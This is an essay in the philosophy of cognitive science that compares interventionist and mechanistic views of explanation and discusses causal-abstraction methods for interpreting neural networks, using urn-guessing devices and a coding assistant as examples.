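The bridge example supports less than the V5 case, which concerns what happens between cause and effect. The lorry's exact weight only describes the same factor more precisely. The V5 case shows that a detail does not explain a perception just because it is about the brain. A mechanist could accept that and ask only for the details that make a difference.

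Campbell, in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, extends interventionism to reasons and asks whether looking for psychological causes has to mean looking for mechanisms. This extension raises a further problem, because an intervention cuts a factor off from its usual causes, and the usual causes of an intention include the person's other beliefs and aims. Intervening on an intention would therefore mean imposing it on someone regardless of what they thought, and it is doubtful whether they would still be acting for reasons. According to Kaiserman's *Interventionism and mental surgery* (2018), Campbell concluded that psychologists need an amended version of interventionism.

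Most experiments in psychology are less drastic and less precise, since they change a person's evidence and let the person's beliefs change in response. Training that alters someone's prior about lighting will also produce other beliefs, such as the belief that they have taken part in an experiment. Rescorla replied that these other beliefs do not undermine the experiment if the Bayesian model is correct, because they can then affect what the person sees only through the quantities in the model, and the training changed only one of those. This reply assumes the model that the experiment is supposed to support, so the model also needs support from other experiments.

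An interventionist can assess the two urn-guessing devices without opening either. The calculator's answers depend on the draws and the signal just as Bayes' rule implies, so the rule explains why it answered 0.84. The same explanation is partly false of the counter, because it implies that a different signal would have changed the counter's answer, when it would not have. A narrower explanation is true of the counter and is still causal, though it too mentions no parts. The counter answered 0.84 because it had received two more red balls than black ones.

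Some interventionists would go further and credit such a device with beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Eronen argues in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* that, on an interventionist theory, beliefs and desires ascribed in this way can be real causes. If so, "it believed that urn A was likelier" could causally explain the calculator's answer, provided that changing the supposed belief would change the answer.

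### Models that only describe

Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* argues that a model can predict behaviour very well without explaining it. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy could predict where the planets would appear by supposing that they moved in circles upon circles, but this did not explain their motion. Someone can build an unbeatable noughts-and-crosses machine out of a construction toy, but a plan of its parts would not explain how people play the game. Craver calls a model *phenomenal* if it matches a system's inputs and outputs but does not describe anything that lies between them.

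Craver adds an argument from usefulness, since somebody could insist that Ptolemy's model does explain the motion of the planets. A phenomenal model helps answer some what-if questions, but a model of the mechanism also shows why inputs and outputs are related as they are, and so under what conditions the relation would change or break down. As evidence that this matters, he cites experiments in which the psychologist Daniel Povinelli had chimpanzees use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of the seven animals learned to insert the stick at the end farther from the peanut. They kept doing so when Povinelli turned the tube over, which put the trap above the peanut and made it harmless. Craver takes this to show that they had learned a rule without understanding why it worked. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the animals lost nothing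 by following the old rule after the tube was turned over.

The argument from usefulness relies on the interventionists' own standard, which Craver takes from Woodward. It shows that knowing the mechanism improves an explanation, which is compatible with Rescorla's view that an explanation can do without it. Rescorla noticed that Craver once called phenomenal models "at best shallow explanations", which would still make them explanations.

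Craver's main case is the model of the nerve impulse that the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. During an impulse, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane rises from about −65 millivolts to about +35 and then falls again. Hodgkin and Huxley expressed the total current I across the membrane as the sum of four currents:

I = C·dV/dt + G_K·n⁴·(V − V_K) + G_Na·m³h·(V − V_Na) + G_l·(V − V_l)

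The first term is the current that charges the membrane, whose capacitance is C. The other terms are the currents carried by potassium ions, sodium ions, and other ions together. Each G is a maximum conductance, or how easily the ions can cross at most, and each V with a subscript is the voltage at which the corresponding current would stop. The variables n, m and h change with voltage and time and determine how much of the maximum conductance is available.

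The shape, size and speed of the impulse follow from this equation, but Hodgkin and Huxley had chosen n, m and h to fit their measurements. They pictured three particles that must move before sodium can pass and a fourth that can block it, so that m³h is the probability that all three have moved and the fourth is not in the way. But they warned that equations of a very different form would probably have done equally well, and that the success of their own equations was no evidence for this picture. Craver agrees. To explain the changes in conductance, later researchers had to discover protein channels in the membrane and find out how they open and close.

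Weber (2008), in *Causes without Mechanisms*, reaches the opposite verdict on the same model. By Woodward's criteria, it explains the impulse because its generalisations hold up under interventions and the relations it describes can change independently of one another. On this view, it does not matter that the equations were partly fitted to data or that the picture behind them was false. Both verdicts have some support. If the maximum sodium conductance is zero, the equation correctly implies that there will be no impulse, so it can help to explain why one failed to occur. But nobody could learn from the equation that the poison tetrodotoxin has this effect, because that requires knowing that sodium passes through channels and that the poison blocks them.

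Craver also requires an explanation to describe the mechanism that actually produces the behaviour. People can multiply with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most people multiply in some other way, so the sticks show only how someone *could* do it. He also warns that "filler terms" such as "encode", "process" and "represent" can hide gaps in an explanation. "Conclude" can be a filler term too. If "the assistant concluded that the task was finished" means only that something in the assistant led from the test report to the stop, it adds almost nothing to the observation that the assistant read the report and stopped.

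### Mapping models onto parts

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this view into a requirement. They hold that a mathematical model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if there is a plausible mapping between elements of the model and elements of the mechanism. Kaplan's fuller statement, which Egan (2017) quotes in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, has two parts:

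- The model's variables correspond to identifiable components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism.
- The dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the components.

Philosophers have read the requirement in stronger and weaker ways. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, takes Kaplan and Craver to mean that a model explains better the more relevant detail it includes. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, deny this. On their account, an explanation must give some information about the mechanism but can leave out most of the details. Kaplan has also told Egan that a model can partly explain something when only some of its variables correspond to components.

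The calculator easily meets the requirement because each quantity in Bayes' rule corresponds to something in the device and the multiplication corresponds to a causal step.

The counter is a harder case. No part of it registers a prior, though one could say that its builder fixed the prior at even odds when writing the table. The likelihoods are less clear. If the counter has stored a difference of d, the draws favour urn A by a ratio of (7/3)^d, so someone could map this ratio onto the stored number and say that the counter carries out part of Bayes' rule. Whether that is a discovery about the counter or just a generous description depends on which mappings are permissible. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk remarked, in a passage Craver quotes, that Hodgkin and Huxley could have described their conductances with lookup tables, since they needed only the right inputs and outputs. A table of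 the calculator's answers would likewise only summarise its behaviour, whereas the same table would describe an actual part of the counter.

*Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (Piccinini and Craver, 2011) applies a similar idea to functional analysis, which explains a capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones. For example, a psychologist might explain how people do long multiplication by saying that they multiply single digits, carry and add. Piccinini and Craver regard such an analysis as a *mechanism sketch*, a description of a mechanism with some of its structure left out. When researchers fill in the missing structure, the sketch becomes a full mechanistic explanation. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a post about the paper, Piccinini concluded that psychology is not autonomous from neuroscience, because the two describe aspects of the same mechanisms.

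On this view, "it weighed the draws against the prior" is a true but incomplete explanation of the calculator's answer. It is a false sketch of how the counter reached its answer, because the counter has no step that weighs a prior. An interventionist would also reject it, because the signal makes no difference to the counter's answer.

Interventionists and mechanists disagree about a third device, which contains a much larger table, with a column for every signal the experimenter can send. It responds to the signal, and its answers match the calculator's for every sequence of draws the table covers. Bayes' rule therefore correctly predicts what it would answer if the draws or the signal were different, but the device never multiplies anything. An interventionist would explain its answers in the same way as the calculator's. A mechanist would say that calling both devices "Bayesian" leaves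 out an important difference, which would show if someone tampered with the parts. Changing a single entry in the table would spoil only the answers that use that entry, whereas a fault in the calculator's multiplication could affect nearly all of its answers.

### Two questions about a balloon

Siegel and Craver think that Woodward and Rescorla were arguing against a view that mechanists do not hold. In Siegel and Craver's reconstruction of the criticism, mechanists accept only models that describe a mechanism, and the gas law describes none, so mechanists would have to deny, implausibly, that the gas law and the heating of the gas explain a balloon's expansion. Siegel and Craver reply that mechanists such as Craver and Kaplan accept two sorts of explanation: *etiological* explanations, which cite earlier causes of what happened, and *constitutive* explanations, which cite the parts that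 underlie it and how they work together.

In Siegel and Craver's example, Anna heats her balloon with a hair dryer and it pops. The gas law helps explain why it popped because it implies how the volume would have changed with the temperature, and they accept Woodward's account of why that is explanatory. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, the gas law only restates the question's premise more exactly, like saying that a sleeping pill works because of its "dormitive virtue".

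They treat Bayesian models of perception the same way. The light on John's retina and his priors are a good explanation of why he sees a green circle, but the model doesn't explain why his visual system roughly follows Bayes' rule, because it only describes that fact. Neuroscientists are now looking for an explanation of it. One suggestion is that people learn some priors over long periods and that the brain stores them in what cells in its sensory areas respond to most strongly.

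Woodward (2014), in *Explanation in Neurobiology*, had defended another kind of model, in which a network of interconnected units recovers a whole memory from part of it. According to Siegel and Craver, Woodward held that such a model can explain memory while leaving out many details about neurons, provided it captures how things depend on one another in the brain. They agree, and add that the model even provides part of a constitutive explanation if the network's organisation resembles the brain's.

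The reply is fair to Craver, who stated in a footnote to his earlier paper that it deals only with constitutive explanation. It is less fair to Rescorla, who had distinguished between explaining a capacity, such as the ability to see depth, and explaining why someone saw a particular object at a particular depth, and had said that psychologists often want to explain the latter. The reply also represents the views of only some mechanists. Siegel and Craver acknowledge that others, such as Peter Machamer and James Bogen, opposed interventionism and complained that its input-output relations leave out how the input becomes the output.

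The distinction removes much of the disagreement, though three matters remain open. Both sides can now agree that Bayes' rule helps to explain why the calculator answered 0.84, but does not explain how the calculator manages to follow the rule. Explaining that requires looking inside the calculator. Bayes' rule also helps to explain the larger-table device's answer, but that device follows the rule in a different way.

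One dispute is whether an explanation of an output is adequate if the capacity behind it remains unexplained. Siegel and Craver say that etiological explanations are legitimate, which implies that it can be. But Craver's argument from usefulness also applies here, since a description of the parts covers what would happen if they broke. Neither side has said when an explanation answers enough what-if questions, and the person asking may have to decide. A programmer who wants to know why the assistant stopped on Tuesday may be satisfied to hear that it took the passed tests as evidence that it had finished. An engineer who must guarantee that it will not stop too early on other tasks has reason to ask how it came to treat passed tests as evidence of being finished.

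Another dispute is over which facts about the parts belong in a constitutive explanation. Siegel and Craver give three examples to show that interventionism does not settle this as it stands. Engaging someone's memory may activate a brain region that contributes nothing to memory but receives signals from one that does. Removing a region may damage memory only because nearby tissue swells. Stimulating a region may bring back memories because the activity spreads to neighbouring regions. Each example supports a true statement about what happens under an intervention, but that statement explains nothing about how memory works. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes a part relevant but have not agreed on one. They also disagree about whether constitutive explanations should stop at cells, molecules or physics.

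Philosophers also still disagree about whether psychology is independent of neuroscience. In their reply, Siegel and Craver accept that a psychologist can explain particular perceptions without neuroscience, but they do not withdraw the claim that functional analyses of *capacities* are mechanism sketches. Several philosophers reject that claim because they think capacities need a different kind of explanation.

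### Explaining by the function computed

Egan accepts that mechanisms matter but denies that a model explains a capacity only to the extent that it maps onto a mechanism's parts. She defends what she calls *function-theoretic explanation*, which identifies the mathematical function a system computes and shows how, in the system's normal surroundings, computing it amounts to exercising the capacity. For instance, one theory holds that people can grasp a cup because their motor system subtracts the hand's position from the cup's. Mathematicians understood vector subtraction long before anyone applied it to the brain, so the theory makes sense of many movements at once and predicts new ones.

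The explanation of why a visual system succeeds includes facts about its surroundings. Three views of four points that do not lie in one plane are enough to work out the only rigid arrangement that would produce those views. A visual system that makes this calculation can recover the shapes of moving objects only because most objects around us are rigid.

Egan's counterexample to the mapping requirement is the brainstem network that turns eye velocities into eye positions. In neuroscientists' detailed model of this network, an eye position corresponds to the state of the whole network, not of any unit or group of units, and a whole is not one of its own components. If the requirement were correct, she argues, calling the network an integrator would not explain anything. A defender could answer that Kaplan also mentions activities and organisation, and that the state of a whole network could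 count as one of these. Egan replies that the requirement would then be only that the brain carry out the computation somehow. That seems right for a model that specifies only inputs and outputs. But if a model also specifies intermediate steps, even the weaker requirement excludes steps that never take place, such as multiplication in a device that only looks up answers in a table.

Egan also answers the charge that such computational models merely describe behaviour. She contrasts them with Kepler's laws, which describe the planets' motion even though the planets do not compute them. In her models, the system produces its behaviour by computing a function. On her account, a system adds if its physical states can be mapped to numbers so that the states for two numbers cause the state for their sum. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that every physical system computes every function. Egan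 rejects their argument, but she grants that if they were right, computing a function would be no different from merely fitting it, and computational models could not explain anything.

At even odds, both urn devices compute the same function of the draws, so Egan could give one explanation for both, just as she says that brains and pocket calculators both add, although they almost certainly do it differently. Once the signal favours urn A, the functions differ, and her view helps describe what goes wrong. The counter's answer of 0.84 is the correct value of the function it computes, but that function no longer suits the task. If a fault turned the stored 2 into −2, the answer of 0.16 would be a miscalculation. Egan argues that a purely physical description does not distinguish correct results from mistakes, since it specifies only which states follow which.

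She insists that a full explanation of cognition also needs the neural mechanism. Finding it would make a function-theoretic explanation more likely to be true, but she denies that the explanation gets its force from the mechanism. This distinction matters for explanations by reasons, too. Finding out whether an assistant concluded that its task was finished may require evidence about the mechanism, even if a good explanation of why it stopped need not mention the mechanism.

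### Why a computation suits its task

Marr proposed that the retina smooths the image and then finds where brightness changes most steeply, which is the "what" of his computational level. Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on computational-level theories*, argues that the "why" has its own explanatory role, which is to show that the computation suits the task because relations among the cells resemble relations among the things the cells represent. Rumana, in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, quotes Shagrir's illustration that sudden changes in the image usually mark the boundaries of objects in our world. If the solid faces of objects changed sharply in how much light they reflected, the same computation would be a poor way to find boundaries.

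Rumana objects that the match is loose even in our world, since the computation misses rounded edges and responds to glare. Marr distinguished a task from its possible solutions, and his own solution was a compromise that kept computation low. Rumana therefore proposes that a mechanism suits a task if it satisfies the constraints on doing the task better than chance, even if it does not mirror the task exactly.

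Shagrir's approach explains why counting is a good way to guess the urn. Each red ball raises the counter's number by one and multiplies the odds for urn A by 7/3, and each black ball does the reverse. The number therefore corresponds to the odds as long as the experimenter chooses the urn by a fair toss. The calculator suits the task for a similar reason, and still does when the toss is unfair. The approach does not explain how either device works inside.

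Rusanen and Lappi, in *On The Scope of Mechanistic Explanation in Cognitive Sciences*, identify two kinds of explanation that they think mechanists cannot accommodate. The first explains parts by the task they perform, such as explaining the wiring of a group of nerve cells by the quantity it computes, whereas constitutive explanations explain wholes by their parts. The second traces formal dependencies between a task and the information it requires, without describing any system that performs the task.

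The urns illustrate a formal dependency. A device needs only the difference between the numbers of red and black balls drawn because the contents of the two urns are mirror images. Suppose that urn B held 40% red balls instead of 30%. A red ball would then favour urn A by 7 to 4, and a black ball would favour urn B by 2 to 1. One of each would no longer cancel out, but would leave a ratio of 7/4 × 1/2, or 7/8. Any device that kept only the difference would lose information it needed, whatever it was made of. This answers a what-if question, as Rusanen and Lappi require of an explanation, but the answer is mathematical and doesn't describe a cause.

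The formal dependency holds equally for the calculator, the counter and a device that answers at random, so it cannot explain why a particular device gave a particular answer. Rusanen and Lappi do not claim otherwise. They say that explaining how human brains actually solve a problem requires mechanisms, and that their own kind of explanation concerns competence. Explaining a system's parts by its task is a stronger claim. "The counter stores the difference because that is all the task requires" explains the counter's design only if an engineer, or a process of learning or selection, arrived at it for that reason.

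*Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* suggests that the disagreement with Piccinini and Craver may be about the nature of tasks. If what counts as a correct guess about the urn does not depend on how any device works inside, then an analysis of the task is not an incomplete description of a device. The condition seems to hold for the urn task, which an experimenter can define before anyone builds a device. It is less clear that it holds for vision. Rumana notes that Marr inferred the retina's task partly from how its cells respond, and inferred the cells' circuits partly from the task.

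### Bickle's challenge

The philosopher John Bickle doubts that neuroscientists still need Marr's computational level. In the decades before Marr wrote, neuroscientists had learned to record from single cells in the visual system, and some expected these recordings to reveal the whole basis of vision. Marr replied that even a complete description of the cells would not explain how people see. Bickle agrees that neuroscientists then offered only descriptions. But he thinks neuroscientists now explain cognition directly by its causal mechanisms, so anyone who wants to keep Marr's method needs a new defence of it.

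Bickle's approach to the urn devices would be to open both cases, change the parts and record how the answers change. An investigator who turned the counter's stored 2 into −2 and saw 0.84 become 0.16 would have found a cause of the answer without using Bayes' rule. With enough such experiments, the investigator could explain every answer either device gives. The rational-level explanation might have suggested where to look, but the finished explanation would not include it.

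Siegel and Craver's examples of misleading brain interventions are a reason for caution about how quickly neuroscientists can reach that point with a brain, though better experiments could correct such errors. Even after perfect experiments on the parts, however, the investigator would know how the counter produces 0.84, but not that 0.84 is the right answer when the toss is fair and too low when the experimenter favours urn A. Whether the answer is right depends on how the experimenter chooses the urn, which no examination of the counter could reveal. Rumana therefore treats mechanistic explanations and explanations of a mechanism's fit with its task as complementary. An explanation of why the counter displayed a certain number can leave out the toss, but an explanation of why its answers used to be reliable and then stopped being so must include it.

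## Formal results on when a simple causal model fits a complicated system

Whether the counter carries out part of Bayes' rule depends on which mappings between its parts and the rule are allowed. Computer scientists can approach such questions mathematically using *causal abstraction*, a relation in which a simple causal model gives the same results as a detailed one under matching interventions. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns and human brains, but it suits artificial neural networks best, because an experimenter can read and change every number inside them.

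### Intervening and translating

In this theory, a causal model consists of variables, each with one function that computes its value from other variables or, for an input, sets it to a constant. Running the model means computing all the values in order, starting from the inputs. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant.

Let L be a detailed model, such as a neural network, and let H be a simple one. An *alignment map*, τ, translates states of L into values of the variables in H, and a second rule, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call the pair an *exact transformation* if the following equation holds for every intervention i that ω covers:

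τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the detailed model after the intervention, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. The left side comes from intervening on the detailed model, running it and translating the result. The right side comes from translating the intervention and running the simple model. The simple model fits if the two sides are always equal.

In the easiest case to picture, each variable in the simple model corresponds to its own group of variables in the detailed one. Some detailed variables may belong to no group.

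### Same or different

Psychologists sometimes show an animal or a child two pairs of objects and test whether it can tell if the same relation holds in each pair. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this task, but pigeons have not.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit of seven variables that solves the task. Its inputs A1 to A4 are each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and the answer C is 1, meaning "yes", if B1 equals B2.

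They also describe a small neural network with 13 variables: four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and one output. It uses the function ReLU(n), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer compares the members of each pair:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

Let p = h1 + h2, which is the gap between the members of the first pair, and let q = h3 + h4, the gap in the second pair. The second hidden layer then contains ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output adds these up with weights of 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

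y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

Under the alignment map, each input corresponds to itself, B1 is 1 when h1 equals h2, B2 is 1 when h3 equals h4, and the answer is "yes" when y is 0. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), only the second pair matches. The first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0), so p is 1, q is 0, and y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "no". In the circuit, B1 is 0 and B2 is 1, so its answer is also "no".

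That shows only that the two models agree about one input. An *interchange intervention* can test whether h1 and h2 play the same causal role as B1. The experimenter runs a model on another input, records some of its inner values, and substitutes them for the corresponding values in the original run. On the input (0, 0, 1, 1), whose first pair matches, h1 and h2 are both 0. Putting these values into the run on (1, 0, 1, 1) makes p equal to 0, so y is 0 and the network's answer becomes "yes". The corresponding intervention on the circuit sets B1 to 1. B2 is already 1, so the circuit's answer also becomes "yes".

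The table shows this and some other changes to the run on (1, 0, 1, 1).

| Change | h1, h2 | h3, h4 | y | Network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | no |
| h1, h2 from a run with first pair (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | no |
| h1, h2 from a run with first pair (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| h3, h4 from a run with second pair (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
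| h1, h2 both set to 1 by hand | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.02 | no | yes |

The models differ in the last row. Since h1 equals h2, the map would set B1 to 1, but the network computes a gap of 2 from the pair. No input can produce these values, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow the alignment map to leave such states untranslated, and interchange interventions never produce them in h1 and h2. The circuit therefore describes the network in states that inputs can produce, but may be wrong when damage or tampering puts the network in other states.

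Most simple models fit real networks imperfectly, so researchers usually report *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of interchange interventions after which the simple model and the network give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger handmade network for the same task that scores 100%. Each of the four positions can hold one of three shapes, so there are 81 possible inputs. Each intervention runs the network on one input and takes the values for the two pairs from two others, which gives 81³, or 531,441, possible interventions.

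### What a conclusion has to do

This theory clarifies what different explanations by reasons commit someone to. An explanation that mentions only inputs and outputs amounts to a model with two variables, one causing the other. It fits the system if it correctly predicts what the system would do with other inputs. "It stopped because the tests passed" is such an explanation, so someone can check it without looking inside the assistant.

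An explanation that cites a belief or a conclusion needs an inner variable that passes the interchange test. In the urn-guessing counter, the stored number passes as a measure of how strongly the draws favour urn A. Replacing a stored 2 with the −2 from a run with one red and three black balls changes the counter's answer as it should if the number has this meaning, which is causal evidence for the mapping. But nothing in the counter passes the test for the prior, because the counter ignores the signal.

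More surprisingly, if the device with the larger table stores the same difference and uses it with the signal to look up an answer, it passes every test the calculator passes for a model whose three variables are the prior, the strength of the evidence and the answer. The model specifies how the answer depends on the other two variables, but not whether a device multiplies or consults a table. Someone who thinks this distinction matters can add variables for the steps of the multiplication, and the table will then fail. The mechanist's complaint that calling the devices "Bayesian" hides a difference between them thus becomes a claim about which variables the explanation should include.

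The interchange test can also be too easy to pass. Suppose a researcher treats a coding assistant's *entire* internal state, just after it reads the test report, as its conclusion about whether the task is finished. Replacing that state with one from a run in which the tests passed will make the assistant stop, because nothing remains of the original run. The swap would have the same effect on any assistant that stops when tests pass, whatever happens inside it. The interchange test is harder to pass for the same-or-different circuit, because the experimenter has to change B1 while leaving B2 alone.

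Conclusions likewise affect what people do in combination with their aims, which suggests a better test for the assistant. Suppose the assistant has been told to begin a second task once it finishes the first, and the tests have failed. A researcher replaces only the part of its state that supposedly holds the conclusion about whether the first task is finished. The replacement comes from a run in which the tests passed and the instructions were to stop. If that part functions as the conclusion, the assistant should begin the second task. If it stops instead, the researcher has transferred something else, perhaps just a command to stop.

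A conclusion must also be capable of being false. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that an inner state represents something only if the state carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state could misrepresent the thing. For example, setting B2 to 0 when the second pair matches makes the circuit misrepresent the pair. But a model that fits a network exactly leaves little room for misrepresentation. If the network treats one particular mismatched pair as a match, a circuit with that exception written into it fits perfectly, and under that circuit the network has made no mistake. The original circuit fits slightly less well, but it lets us explain the wrong answer by a false conclusion. So to say that a system made a mistake, we may have to prefer a simpler model to a more accurate one. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest this can be reasonable if the larger system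 tends to correct such mistakes, or if the simpler model predicts better.

### When any algorithm fits

The variables are harder to find in trained networks than in the handmade one. When researchers trained a network on the same-or-different task, they could not find separate groups of units that corresponded to B1 and B2, but they found the two variables after rotating the space of the units' values.

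Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a small example of why rotation helps. Two units store the numbers x1 and x2 after a rotation of 20 degrees, so the pair (1, 0) becomes about (0.94, −0.34) and (0, 1) becomes about (0.34, 0.94). Each unit depends on both numbers, so changing one unit changes both numbers. Rotating the values back separates the numbers, so an experimenter can change one, rotate again and let the network continue. *Distributed alignment search* is a method for learning the rotation that makes the network's outputs under interchange interventions agree best with those of a proposed algorithm.

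If the theory allows rotations, it is hard to justify excluding more complicated translations, and these can produce strange results. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit with two inner variables, D1 and D2. D1 is 1 if the first pair matches, but nothing depends on it. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. It would be odd to say that this circuit reaches its answer by comparing the two pairs' relations. Yet if B1 is D1, and B2 is 1 whenever D1 equals D2, the translated circuit is exactly the original one. The interventions are odd too, because to set B1 to 0, an experimenter has to rewrite the function for D2 so that it computes whether the second pair differs.

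Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If there is no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different internal states.
- In every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
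- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, the map can compute the algorithm itself, and the network only has to provide states that the map can tell apart. Each internal state identifies the input that produced it, so the map can assign to that state the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. If an intervention on the algorithm would change its output, the map can select an internal state that leads to the new output, because such a state always exists.

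The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm had an inner variable for the order of the names. With a flexible map, it reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on models whose weights were still random. These models could not do the task, so a perfect match did not require the fifth condition. On the same-or-different task, random networks reached over 80%.

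One algorithm for the same-or-different task copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Attempts to fit it failed, with accuracy staying near 50% for every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not flexible enough.

These results revive the argument by Putnam and Searle that every physical system computes every function. Many philosophers had hoped to block it by requiring a computation to match a system's causes as well as its sequence of states. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is an even stronger argument, because causal abstraction already includes that requirement. So finding *some* mapping from a network's states to a reason such as "it concluded that the task was finished" is no evidence that the network concluded anything.

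### Which maps to allow

One reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones such as rotations, partly because later parts of the network can probably make easy use of any information that a linear map can extract from a layer. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. The most flexible maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, so their success was not evidence of what the model had learned.

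But networks need not store information linearly. In one experiment, small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols used the direction of a vector for the symbol and its length for the position. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that some concepts are non-linear, whereas Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. If such cases exist, a researcher using a linear search could wrongly conclude that a model has no state corresponding to a certain belief. Linear maps can also err in the other direction. They sometimes scored higher than the Pythia model's own accuracy on the task, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that even these maps had partly learned the task themselves.

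Researchers have continued to restrict their maps anyway. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, uses distributed alignment search with a small set of directions in the activity of Llama, a language model. It concludes that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, such as months, by ordinary base-10 addition. The evidence supports this conclusion only to the extent that a linear map suits the variables involved.

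Another possibility is to allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity. During training of the largest Pythia model, the map with eight layers of its own worked from the start, while maps with one or two layers worked only later. The complexity a map needs therefore carries information about the network. But it is hard to decide how much added accuracy justifies a given amount of added complexity. Researchers faced the same problem with *probes*, programs that learn to predict some fact from a network's internal states, because a sufficiently complex probe can learn the fact on its own. They proposed several ways to measure the trade-off but never agreed on one.

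A more demanding test is whether the map works in new situations. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned about particular names rather than finding a variable for their order. The test cases must differ from the training cases in a relevant way, because the flexible maps passed ordinary tests on unseen examples even with random networks.

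Geiger, Harding and Icard favour judging explanations by how well they generalise, but they do not conclude that the other maps are false. On their view, a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map connects the two, since an experimenter can use the map to control the network. The map explains the network well only if it helps predict what the network will do in untested cases. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the method in the circuit, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. They cite experiments in which inner variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would succeed at unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

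They add that if we wanted to explain only one precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time, it would be hard to demand more than the minimal kind of implementation. This standard seems too weak for explanations of single events. Saying that an assistant stopped on Tuesday because it concluded that the task was finished also implies things about other cases, such as what it would have done if the same evidence had been worded differently. A map that fits only Tuesday's report doesn't support those implications.

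No finite set of tests can show by itself that a simple causal model fits a system on untested inputs. If the 13-variable network accepts whole numbers as inputs, then for (0, 1, 0, 199) its output is 198 − 0.99 × 200 = 0, or "yes", which is correct because neither pair matches. For (0, 1, 0, 200) its output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, or "no", which is wrong. Testing every number up to 199 in the last position would not have revealed this error. The discussion of *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a general method for constructing such cases by taking a model that fits on the inputs 1 to n and changing what the system does at n + 1. Extending an explanation beyond the tests therefore requires assumptions about how the system works or how it learned, and some of the evidence for those assumptions may come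 from its mechanism.

### Several algorithms for one network

Even when the mapping between model and system must be strict, more than one explanation can fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to search exhaustively. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested two candidate algorithms and found that both fitted the network, with a total of 159 perfect mappings. They also started from the network and searched for *circuits*, parts of it that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 circuits and 45,543 interpretations of what those circuits compute, or more than 500 per circuit on average.

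Preferring the simplest algorithm does not always help us choose between algorithms. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Both combine two intermediate variables, but only the first algorithm has a variable that records whether *any* input is 1.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether explanations need to be unique. For an engineer who wants to predict or control a network, several correct models may be as good as one. For someone asking what a system concluded, whether uniqueness matters depends on how the models differ. If every model that fits has a variable for whether the task is finished, it matters little that they differ on how the system sets that variable. If only some of them have the variable, the claim that the system reached a conclusion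 about whether the task is finished needs further evidence.

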